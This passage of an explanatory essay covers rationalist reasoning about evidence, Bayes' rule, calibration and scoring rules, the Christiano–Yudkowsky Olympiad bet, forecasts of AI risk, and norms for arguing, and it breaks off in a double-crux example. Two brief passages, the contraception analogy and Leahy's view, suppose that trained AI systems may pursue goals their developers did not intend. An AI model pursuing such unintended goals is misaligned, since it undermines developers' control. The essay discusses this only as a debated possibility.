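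A belief has to rule things out to gain support, because it has only 100% probability to divide among the possible outcomes. Yudkowsky writes, "If you are equally good at explaining any story, you have zero knowledge." If one forecaster gives each of ten outcomes a 10% chance, and another gives one outcome 80% and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the other nine, the 80% outcome favours the second forecaster by 8 to 1. Any other outcome favours the first. A vague theory avoids the second forecaster's risk but cannot gain much support.

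The norm still permits beliefs about things nobody can see. Someone who drops a bowling ball from a roof 120 metres up can use the strength of gravity to predict a crash about five seconds later, although they can see only gravity's effects. Yudkowsky's example of an empty belief is phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off, which he says they used to explain fires only after the event. This is unfair to them, because the theory suggested that a metal should get lighter as it burns, and the finding that metals get heavier counted against it. Some defenders then proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, which saved the theory by giving up one of its predictions, so a metal's loss of weight could no longer have counted in its favour.

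### Arguments found after the conclusion

A list of true facts can mislead if somebody has chosen which ones to include. Yudkowsky's example in *The Bottom Line* is an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond and then fills the space above with every sign in its favour. A curious person first lists all the signs on both boxes, and then estimates an 85% chance that the diamond is in box B. Different signs would have changed that estimate, but the arguer's conclusion depended only on which owner paid more, so no argument added afterwards can make it a better guide to where the diamond is.

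Yudkowsky meant this mainly as a warning against self-deception. A driver who hears the brakes squeal but doesn't want to pay for repairs can look for reasons to think the car is fine. The driver's safety depends on how they decided whether to repair it, not on how good the excuses are. Zack Davis argues in *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”* that an argument can improve a conclusion only if it could have changed it. People may therefore start from a guess, as scientists do, as long as what they find can overturn it. A passage in *Against the Bottom Line* adds that a conclusion is only as good as the method that picked it, and that some methods turn out better than others for the people who use them.

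Someone listening to the arguer can still treat the arguments as evidence. If boxes with diamonds more often have a blue stamp, the stamp on box B is evidence that it contains a diamond, whoever points it out. Demski reports having taken *The Bottom Line* to mean that listeners should ignore the arguments and look only at why the speaker came to hold the view. That would mean rejecting a valid mathematical proof because its author had never tried to prove the opposite. Demski advises judging how convincing a case the arguer could be expected to make, then becoming more confident if the actual case is better and less confident if it is worse.

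The same report can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the reporter chose what to include. Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they chose those three flips before tossing the coin, the odds are 8 to 1 that it favours heads. If they report every head and leave out the tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

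Yudkowsky warns readers not to dismiss every opponent as a clever arguer, since that would be another way to protect a conclusion chosen in advance.

### Scientific and legal evidence

*Rational Evidence*, by Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace, defines rational evidence as any observation whose probability depends on whether the hypothesis is true. Courts and scientists are stricter. In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a police commissioner who privately tells a friend the name of the city's crime boss. The friend would be foolish to insult the boss, but a court should not imprison him on the commissioner's word. If courts did, crime bosses would take more care to stay anonymous, and corrupt officials would accuse innocent people. Excluding such testimony protects the courts over many cases, though it sometimes means losing good evidence. According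 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, the world's legal systems do not all share one approach to evidence and proof.

Yudkowsky requires scientific knowledge to consist of general claims that anyone can test by experiment. He wrote that he was wearing white socks as he typed, which readers could reasonably believe but could not test. When a commenter asked whether this meant a paper about a single supernova was not science, Yudkowsky replied that the data were evidence for scientific generalisations, while the observation itself was a historical fact. Many astronomers would probably find that distinction odd, but his main point does not depend on it. Scientific standards such as the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance are conventions, and a result that just misses the threshold is still evidence.

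"There is no scientific evidence for this" may therefore mean only that nobody has run the experiment. A drawback of the broader definition is that it includes rumours and anecdotes that a court or a journal would exclude, so each reader has to judge how reliable they are.

### Evidence about systems nobody has built

Early arguments about the danger of superhuman AI relied heavily on thought experiments, analogies and toy models, which are small mathematical or simulated systems that leave out most of reality. All of these can be evidence under the broad definition, but it is hard to say how strong they are.

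A thought experiment provides no new observations, but it can help people notice that their beliefs conflict, because they haven't worked out everything that follows from those beliefs. An ideal reasoner would have done so already and would learn nothing from one. For example, describing a machine that is very intelligent but indifferent to people is a fair reply to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind. If the description contains no contradiction, "must" is too strong, but the description can't be used to estimate how many real machines would be indifferent.

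Analogies can be evidence because they rest on observations. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception, and some researchers infer that training an AI towards a goal may produce a system that pursues a different one. The invention of contraception is evidence for this if it would be less likely in a world where trained systems reliably acquire the intended goals. But natural selection had no developer who watched for unwanted goals and changed the conditions to correct them, so the likelihood ratio may be close to 1. Writers also choose their analogies, and someone who wants a reassuring one can point to dogs, which breeders succeeded in making friendly. Several analogies that all assume AI training resembles biological evolution are not independent evidence, because an error in that assumption would undermine them all.

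A toy model is weak evidence if it would probably have shown the effect even if full-scale systems lack it, as when the builder adjusted the model until the effect appeared. Suppose the effect has a 90% chance of appearing in the model if future systems will have the problem, and a 60% chance if they will not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a belief of 20% to 27%. The ratio should be higher if the effect still appears when the model's assumptions are changed. Experiments on existing AI systems provide better evidence, but applying their results to more capable systems still requires an assumption about how similar the systems are.

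Carlsmith warns against the opposite error of discounting a danger because it seems abstract. For years he accepted the arguments about AI, but the danger felt unreal to him, and he took that feeling as a reason for doubt. He now gives it less weight, and quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who compares the abstractness of AI risk to that of the Second World War in 1935. Things people have never seen often feel unreal to them whether or not those things are coming, so the feeling of unreality has a likelihood ratio near 1.

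### Priors, missing hypotheses and invented numbers

Bayes' rule requires prior odds, and people can disagree widely about them. Suppose two people see the same observation, with a likelihood ratio of 8, and one starts at 1% and the other at 50%. They end up at 7% and 89%. After four independent observations of that strength, they are at 98% and above 99.9%. Defenders of Bayesian reasoning reply that shared evidence eventually outweighs the priors, as long as nobody starts at exactly zero and everyone agrees on the likelihood ratios. This argument works well when evidence is plentiful, but with only a few weak observations about future AI, much of the disagreement will come from the priors.

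Frequentists, who treat probability as frequency, avoid the problem by not assigning probabilities to unprecedented future events, according to a commenter on *Bayesian Mindset*. But people still have to decide what to do about those events. According to *Amount of Evidence*, complicated hypotheses need more evidence, which means giving them lower priors. This narrows the choice of priors, though the preference for simplicity needs its own defence. The odds form of Bayes' rule at least separates the prior from the strength of the evidence. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, part of a forensic-science text, sets out the same formula. A forensic expert can use it to tell a court how strongly a DNA match supports the prosecution without saying how likely the defendant's guilt was before the match. Somebody writing about AI can likewise report the strength of the evidence and let readers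 supply their own priors.

A harder problem is that the right hypothesis may not be among those being considered. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. An unseen planet was a good guess, because similar reasoning had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. The correct explanation was Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, and no astronomer in 1859 could have put odds on it. Astronomers could have used Bayes' rule to conclude that an unseen planet was more likely than an error in the observations, but not that either was likely to be right.

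The usual advice is to reserve some probability for "something else" and redistribute it when someone proposes a new hypothesis. The amount to reserve is a guess, and nobody can say how well a hypothesis they have not thought of would predict the data. The objection is therefore still a reason to be cautious about any high probability in a new field.

People also make up the likelihoods. The legal scholar Michael Risinger argues that formal symbols are powerful when defensible numbers are available, but can become "an act of mystification" without them. If someone multiplies five guessed likelihood ratios and each is twice what it should be, the final odds are 32 times too high, so a probability that should be 20% comes out as 89%.

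Using a range can limit the damage. If a likelihood ratio might be anywhere from 2 to 20, a prior of 1% rises to between about 2% and 17%. If the decision would be the same at both ends, it doesn't need a better estimate. People who make even a rough guess also have to ask how probable the observation would be if they were wrong. Davis compares Bayesian reasoning to the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine that nobody can build. It is as efficient as physics allows between two given temperatures, so engineers judge real engines against it. The comparison supports using Bayes' rule to find mistakes in an argument, such as counting the same evidence twice, but not trusting a figure like 37% calculated from a string of guesses. Forecasters can score their guesses for accuracy, but only on questions that already have an answer.

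## Calibration and how it is scored

People are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, the things they call 90% likely about 90% of the time, and so on. One false claim made at 70% confidence does not show that the 70% was wrong, because about three in ten such claims should fail. Even ten claims are too few to judge by. Someone whose "90%" claims come true only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right.

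### Calibration, resolution and accuracy

A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and three people estimate the chance of rain each morning. Ann says 30% every day. Ben says 90% on 20 days, and it rains on 18 of them. He says 15% on the other 80 days, and it rains on 12 of them. Cara says 60% on every day that it rains and 40% on every day that it doesn't.

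Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ann has no resolution, which is the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, so her forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Cara has perfect resolution but poor calibration, since it always rains when she says 60% and never when she says 40%. Accuracy, in the everyday sense, is how often a forecaster would be right if they had to answer yes or no, and Cara would be right every day.

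The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines calibration and resolution in one number. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The score splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between a forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast. Resolution is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall frequency of rain, 30%. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, so it is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, for all three people.

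| | Calibration error | Resolution | Right if forced to say yes or no | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 86% | 0.12 |
| Cara | 0.16 | 0.21 | 100% | 0.16 |

Ben has the best score, but someone who knew Cara's record would do better to use her forecasts, treating 60% as certain rain and 40% as no chance of rain. Nobody could improve Ann's forecasts this way, because they contain no information about which days will be wet.

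### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The main alternative is the logarithmic score. For each claim, it is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The score is in bits, and lower is again better. Suppose four people make the same ten claims, nine of which are true, and each person uses a single confidence level for all ten.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
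|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.098 | 0.68 |
| 99.9% | 0.100 | 1.00 |

The person who said 90% does best under both rules, but the logarithmic rule penalizes extreme confidence more heavily. The Brier penalty for one claim cannot exceed 1, so moving from 90% to 99.9% raises the overall penalty only slightly. Under the logarithmic rule, the person who said 99.9% scores about the same as the one who said 50% throughout, and the one false claim would give anybody who said 100% an infinitely bad score.

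Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really think. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If someone believes a claim with probability p and reports q, their expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q = p. Dropping the squares would ruin this. If the penalty were just the gap between forecast and outcome, a person who was 70% sure would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%, so exaggerating would pay.

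Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. A Brier score of 0.2 might be excellent for predicting whether a pandemic will start but would be very bad for predicting whether the sun will rise. The choice of scoring rule can also affect who wins. Scott Alexander's blog ran a forecasting contest in 2023, and *Open Thread 320* reported that the scoring instructions were ambiguous and that the other reading would have produced different winners. According to *Open Thread 319*, the median entrant did better than someone who answered 50% to everything, but the average score was worse than that person's would have been, which can happen when a minority of entrants do very badly.

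### Forecasts, bets and markets

Many LessWrong users put probabilities in ordinary posts and comments, writing, for example, that they are 80% sure a result will replicate. The word "likely" might mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another, so nobody can score a prediction that uses it.

A public bet also gives people a reason to be honest and makes them agree in advance on what would settle the question. If one person thinks an event is 8% likely and another thinks 16%, the second can pay the first 12 cents for a promise of $1 if it happens, and both expect to gain. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager its author made on Twitter. The terms came largely from a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to adjudicate any dispute. Michael Vassar, who took the other side, asked the author how winning such bets could be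 used to change people's minds.

In a prediction market, many people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents for a $1 contract suggests a probability of about 30%. Manifold, a site popular with rationalists, uses play money. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines and scores them. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says prediction markets have made forecasting a multibillion-dollar industry, and it puts the best AI forecasters close to top humans. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems in its comparisons on Metaculus. It also calls claims of parity doubtful when they rest on questions whose answers were already known, because information about the answers can leak into the test.

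Market prices are imperfect estimates of probability. In early 2022, one trader thought a contract on AI winning Olympiad gold was far overpriced, but complained that betting against it would tie up money for years. Other investors in that position may stay away and leave the price wrong.

### How well calibrated LessWrong's users are

The 2014 LessWrong survey asked respondents ten general-knowledge questions and how likely each of their answers was to be right. The organiser at first found their calibration horrendous. On a question about the best-selling video game, people who were 50% sure were right only 13% of the time, and people who were 100% sure were right only 44% of the time. On easy questions, respondents seemed far too unsure of their answers.

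Judging calibration one question at a time is misleading, as a commenter explained with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and someone correctly gives heads an 80% chance on each of 100 tosses. They will look underconfident on the 80 or so "easy" tosses that land heads and very overconfident on the rest. A fair test has to pool the questions. Another reader pooled the answers of 1,141 respondents and found that they expected to get 4.79 of the ten questions right on average and actually got 4.40. For each increase of 10 percentage points in stated probability, respondents were right 9.1 points more often, compared with 10 for perfect calibration.

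| Group in the 2014 survey | People | Expected number right | Actual number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,141 | 4.79 | 4.40 |
| Had read the Sequences | 357 | 4.69 | 4.46 |
| High test scores | 260 | 5.14 | 4.99 |
| At least 1,000 karma (points from other users' votes) | 127 | 4.98 | 4.83 |
| Had attended a Center for Applied Rationality workshop | 91 | 4.42 | 4.27 |

All these groups were slightly overconfident, but the people most involved in the community were less so. Practice may explain this, but people who were already careful may have been more likely to join in, and respondents with high test scores did equally well. The gaps are also small enough for details of the test to matter. Without the question about video games, the high-karma group would have shown almost no overconfidence. If misspelled answers had been marked strictly, the gap for all respondents would have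 been 0.54 of a question instead of 0.39.

Later surveys provide less evidence. In 2023, respondents estimated the weight of the Mars rover Opportunity and gave the probability that their estimate was within 10% of the true figure. The average probability from 460 people was 22%, but only about 12% were that close. This is overconfidence again, but on a single question, and some people may have given the launch weight of the whole spacecraft. In 2024, 279 people took part, and average Brier scores in different groups ranged from about 0.20 to 0.23. The organiser did not know whether such differences meant anything, since no outside group had answered the same questions.

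People may be reasoning well even when there is a real gap between their confidence and their accuracy. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst asks when researchers may infer irrational overconfidence from finding, say, that only 60% of the opinions people hold with 80% confidence are true. A test full of trick questions would make sensible people look overconfident, because their usual clues would mislead them.

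### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, has long disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether AI will progress smoothly or in sudden jumps. In November 2021 they looked for a question that they would answer differently and that would be settled soon. They found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. About 8% of contestants win gold.

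*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% probability that an AI built before the contest would reach a gold-medal score, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They staked credibility instead of money. Christiano also gave a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and included a rule for identifying that problem, but Yudkowsky did not take up that question.

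Christiano later explained how he would judge the result, in a comment on Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to be finished before 15 July 2025 and take no more than 4.5 hours on each day's problems. Only complete solutions would count, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. He also noticed that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted quite the same thing. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano would have given about a 10% chance to an AI solving the 2025 problems by then.

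In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard but needed two to three days of computation. A year later an advanced version of its Gemini model scored 35 out of 42 within the time limit, solving five of the six problems perfectly. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that the Olympiad's coordinators had graded the answers by the criteria they used for students. According to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI had also announced a gold-medal result, obtained in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that the condition had been met, and Yudkowsky won. Neither system solved the hardest problem, so the event that Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen.

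Yudkowsky had given gold a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2, or one bit. Under the logarithmic rule, Christiano's penalty was 3.64 bits and Yudkowsky's was 2.64. A reader who treated the two forecasts as rival hypotheses and gave them equal weight beforehand would now give Yudkowsky's 67% and Christiano's 33%. A reader who began with 80% on Christiano's would still give it 67%.

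If no AI had won gold, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and a reader who started with equal weights would have moved only to 52% and 48%. The asymmetry is fair because that reader thought gold only 12% likely, so the expected weight on Yudkowsky after the result was 0.12 × 67% + 0.88 × 48%, or about 50%, the same as before.

But one bit is too much for judging the two men's general views about AI. Christiano first wrote that Yudkowsky should get double his weight, then withdrew this as a rule after a commenter proposed a factor of 1.05. Each had thought about the question for a few hours at most, and a person can be right about AI in general while misjudging how hard Olympiad problems are. Suppose there is one chance in four that the bet tested their general views, and otherwise both views implied the same 12%. The ratio is then

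(0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.12) / (0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.12) = 0.13 / 0.11,

or about 1.2, which moves equal weights to 54% and 46%. The one in four is a guess, but some such discount is necessary.

How they found the bet is another reason to give it less weight. Christiano later pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the one of Christiano's predictions he disagreed with most, so it was more likely than a random one to be a mistake. Christiano thought he had overestimated the difficulty of problems in a field he knew well, although he also said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Yudkowsky had named several events he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before any AI catastrophe, but they could not turn those into a bet that would settle soon.

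Others had given the outcome a higher probability than either man. One commenter in 2022 put the chance of gold at 30%, and early traders on Manifold had pushed the price to 58% before the sceptical trader brought it down to 40%. A forecast of 40% beats Yudkowsky's 16% because it gave the outcome 2.5 times the probability.

Christiano had also written in advance that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. To be consistent, he should have planned to lower it to 23.7% if no AI won. Stating the size of the change beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The size may still be wrong, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals were weak evidence of new ability. The five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder. With a different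 set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold.

The wording of a question can decide who wins. The real-money market *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* was on whether an AI would win gold, but its rules named the websites of two particular prizes as the sources for the answer. "Yes" contracts ended up trading at a tenth of a cent. A trader who correctly predicted what AI would be able to do could still lose all the money they bet by overlooking that rule.

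### What forecasters and experts had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened on 38 questions. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI achieved on four tests.

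| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were about as doubtful as Christiano about Olympiad gold, and the superforecasters were much more doubtful. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this treats the questions as independent. Rapid progress in language models affected all of them, so the evidence is much weaker than 65 to 1.

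Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across the 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts seem to have expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, but they were closer to right in only one. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but individual participants did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change.

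### Are probabilities of catastrophe any use to governments?

Participants in the same tournament estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Members of the AI safety community often state such an estimate, nicknamed p(doom), and some use it to argue for new laws.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that it can make sense to give a probability to a unique event, but argue that no one has good grounds for these particular probabilities. Car insurers can estimate risk from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact by combining records of small ones with physics. AI has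 no comparable past cases, and no theory predicts how technology and governments will develop. The estimates are therefore guesses, and they vary widely. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, and few participants changed their minds, even after months of discussion and with money on offer for persuading others.

A forecaster who can't explain a forecast well might still earn trust through a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that ordinary scores cannot show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being 95% sure which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

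Those figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, luck affects both alike and mostly cancels out. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough with the logarithmic score, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. So exaggeration at that level is detectable in principle, but detecting it for risks of one in a million would still take far more forecasts than anybody makes. The forecaster's record on other rare events also might not apply to AI.

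Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is illegitimate for a state to restrict people's freedom, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, based on a probability estimate that the forecaster cannot justify to the people affected. People also interpret the same estimate very differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her estimate of 15% as optimistic.

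One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would increase the danger, as the two also claim. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to help if it were high. Their answer in the essay is that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. Many people share that political principle, but it does not show that the risk is low.

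Defenders of forecasting add that officials who refuse to name a probability still have to act as if the risk were large or small. With explicit numbers, people can at least see where they disagree, and can later check who was right on questions that resolve sooner. The precision they need depends on the decision. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a safety measure would halve its probability. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile if the catastrophe is more than 0.02% likely. If it costs $100 billion, the threshold is 2%. People whose estimates are 0.4% and 3% can agree on the cheap measure but not on the expensive one. The objection is therefore strongest against costly restrictions, which Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose.

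Another reader pointed out a difficulty for both sides, which is that a forecast of catastrophe includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. If someone gives a low number because they expect strong precautions, it would be a mistake to cite that number as a reason not to take any. The useful figures for policy are the probabilities of catastrophe with and without a given measure. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) agrees that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends describing uncertainty in ways that don't reduce it to a single probability.

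Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build up a relevant track record on them. They warn that these milestones need careful definitions. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exam performance, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a poor guide to whether AI can replace workers.

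### From short questions to a one-off event

Forecasters become calibrated by making many predictions and finding out which were right. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), published just before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned that such contests are badly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock also helped run the tournament.

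Success on short questions may also depend on habits that fail when something unprecedented happens. Most things change little over a few months, so a person can do well by predicting little change. This is partly why the simple no-change rule beat individual participants in the tournament. Someone who followed it could have an excellent record without knowing anything about when a trend will break. Extrapolating from past harm has a similar weakness. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that doing this with the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but the estimate would apply only to current technology, and people are worried about future systems.

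In the tournament, participants who were more accurate on the 38 settled questions were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the others. This was a weak test, because there were few questions and the groups differed little in accuracy. Nobody can yet use the short-term scores to choose between the 3% and 0.38% forecasts.

Waiting until 2100 would hardly help show whether superforecasters or domain experts gave the better forecast of AI-caused extinction. If no such extinction has happened by then, the likelihood ratio will be 0.9962 / 0.97, which favours the superforecasters' median by less than 3%. If it has happened, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts. Intermediate questions are more informative. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 the existence of artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI as capable as people across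 most kinds of work. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

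## Rules for arguing and disagreeing

Many disputes on LessWrong concern events that are decades away or may never happen, so nobody can score forecasts about them yet. People who disagree about these events have to argue instead. Rationalists have rules for checking an argument and for dealing with the person who makes it.

### Bad steps and disputed words

A step in an argument is locally valid if it can never lead from true statements to a false one. Yudkowsky (2018) takes the idea from algebra in *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization*. If x = y, then 2x = 2y, whatever the numbers are. But xy = xz does not imply y = z, because x might be 0, and 0 × 4 = 0 × 17. A student who cancels the x when it happens to be 2 gets a true answer, but the step is still invalid.

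The norm is to judge each step of an argument without regard to its conclusion. Yudkowsky imagines people who accept the science of global warming and hear an ally cite one scorching day last summer as evidence. Some excuse the argument because the day was part of a worldwide run of record highs. Others reject it because they would dismiss a single cold day cited by the other side, and Yudkowsky would trust these people more. Strictly speaking, a hot day is very weak evidence of warming, but under the norm anyone who counts it must also count a cold day as very weak evidence against warming.

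Outside mathematics, most steps in an argument are only probable. If each of ten steps is 95% likely to hold given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 60% chance of holding, even though no single step looks weak. Good steps can also lead to a false conclusion when a fact is missing. The physicist Lord Kelvin had several careful arguments that the Earth was less than 100 million years old, and they all failed because nobody yet knew about nuclear reactions.

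Many disputes come from a word that two people use differently. Rationalists then "taboo" the word, after the party game in which players must describe something without naming it. In Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words*, two people disagree about whether an unheard falling tree makes a sound. Without the word "sound", one says that the tree causes acoustic vibrations and the other that it causes no auditory experiences, and both are right. A synonym for "sound" would not have settled the dispute. The companion essay *Replace the Symbol with the Substance* recommends describing a thing as if seeing it for the first time, such as describing a baseball bat as a tapering wooden rod that a person can grip at one end.

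Sometimes the exercise uncovers a real disagreement. Two people who argue about whether a chatbot "understands" chemistry may agree that it can solve new exam problems and still disagree about whether it is conscious. At other times the word itself matters, as when a court has to decide whether a killing was "murder" because the punishment depends on the answer.

### Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

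Attacking a straw man means refuting a weaker argument than the one an opponent made. Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of a view that one can construct, even if the opponent never put it that way. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. People pass it if they can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters can.

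Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test can call for different responses. Suppose a resident opposes a new data centre because she thinks it will poison the town's water. An engineer is sure that it won't, but thinks it will raise electricity bills. If he steelmans her opposition, he will discuss the bills. To pass the ideological Turing test, he has to explain why she fears for the water, and may learn that a factory once contaminated the river and denied it. He has not answered her if he discusses only the bills, but the council may never hear the better reason to refuse permission if he discusses only the water.

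Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, thinks understanding people's views should usually come before steelmanning them. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), he treats what somebody believes as a factual question, so a listener who improves a belief before reporting it gets the answer wrong. He also rejects "charity" as a norm because people use the word both for being kind to opponents and for describing them accurately. He quotes Yudkowsky, who would reserve steelmanning for cases such as a garbled popular account of quantum mechanics, where the reader wonders what a competent person might have meant. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, complained that "steel-man" versions of his arguments rarely resembled his views.

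Zack Davis took the other side in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Davis usually wants to know about the world, and only incidentally about other people's ideas of it. Davis could not pass an Ideological Turing Test (ITT) for belief in extrasensory perception and doesn't think learning to would be worth the time. Davis also doesn't think critics should have to pass a test on Davis's views before pointing out a mistake. Programmers routinely accept a colleague's suggestion with corrections of their own, and Davis sees no reason to treat arguments differently. Davis admits that people who think they are improving an argument sometimes make it worse, and in that case would ask them to restate the original.

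The best approach depends partly on the purpose. A commenter on Bensinger's post wanted philosophers who criticise a paper to address any better argument close to the one in it, since readers mainly want to know which conclusions are correct. In a negotiation, what the other side actually thinks matters more. A commenter on Davis's reply asked how anyone could strengthen an idea they did not understand, which is a good reason to attempt the ideological Turing test first. Anyone who then improves an argument should make clear that it differs from the original. Yudkowsky suggests that someone who rejects the other person's reason for a claim but accepts the claim for a different reason should say so, and ask whether that is enough to move on. The other person may say no because their original reason matters later in the argument.

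### Double crux, step by step

A crux is a belief that would change someone's mind about the disputed question if it turned out to be false. Debaters have an incentive to hide their cruxes, for instance among ten other supporting points, so that opponents waste effort on the rest. Double crux is a method for revealing cruxes instead. Sabien presented it to LessWrong in *Double crux* (2017) on behalf of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches it at workshops. Two people look for a statement that they disagree about and that is a crux for both. They might agree, for example, that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not if they don't. They can then look for evidence on whether uniforms prevent bullying. In the version he wrote for CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts agreement on such an if-then statement as success, even if neither person has changed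 their mind about uniforms.

In December 2022 Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI safety company, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind discussed why Leahy was the more pessimistic about AI. According to Jimenez (2023), in *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, Leahy expected AI systems to gain abilities in sudden jumps and then behave very differently from what their developers intended. Two imaginary researchers who disagree about such jumps, Mira and Jonas, could follow the handbook's five steps like this:

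1. **Find a disagreement.** Mira thinks today's safety methods are 20% likely to work on much more capable AI. Jonas says 70%.
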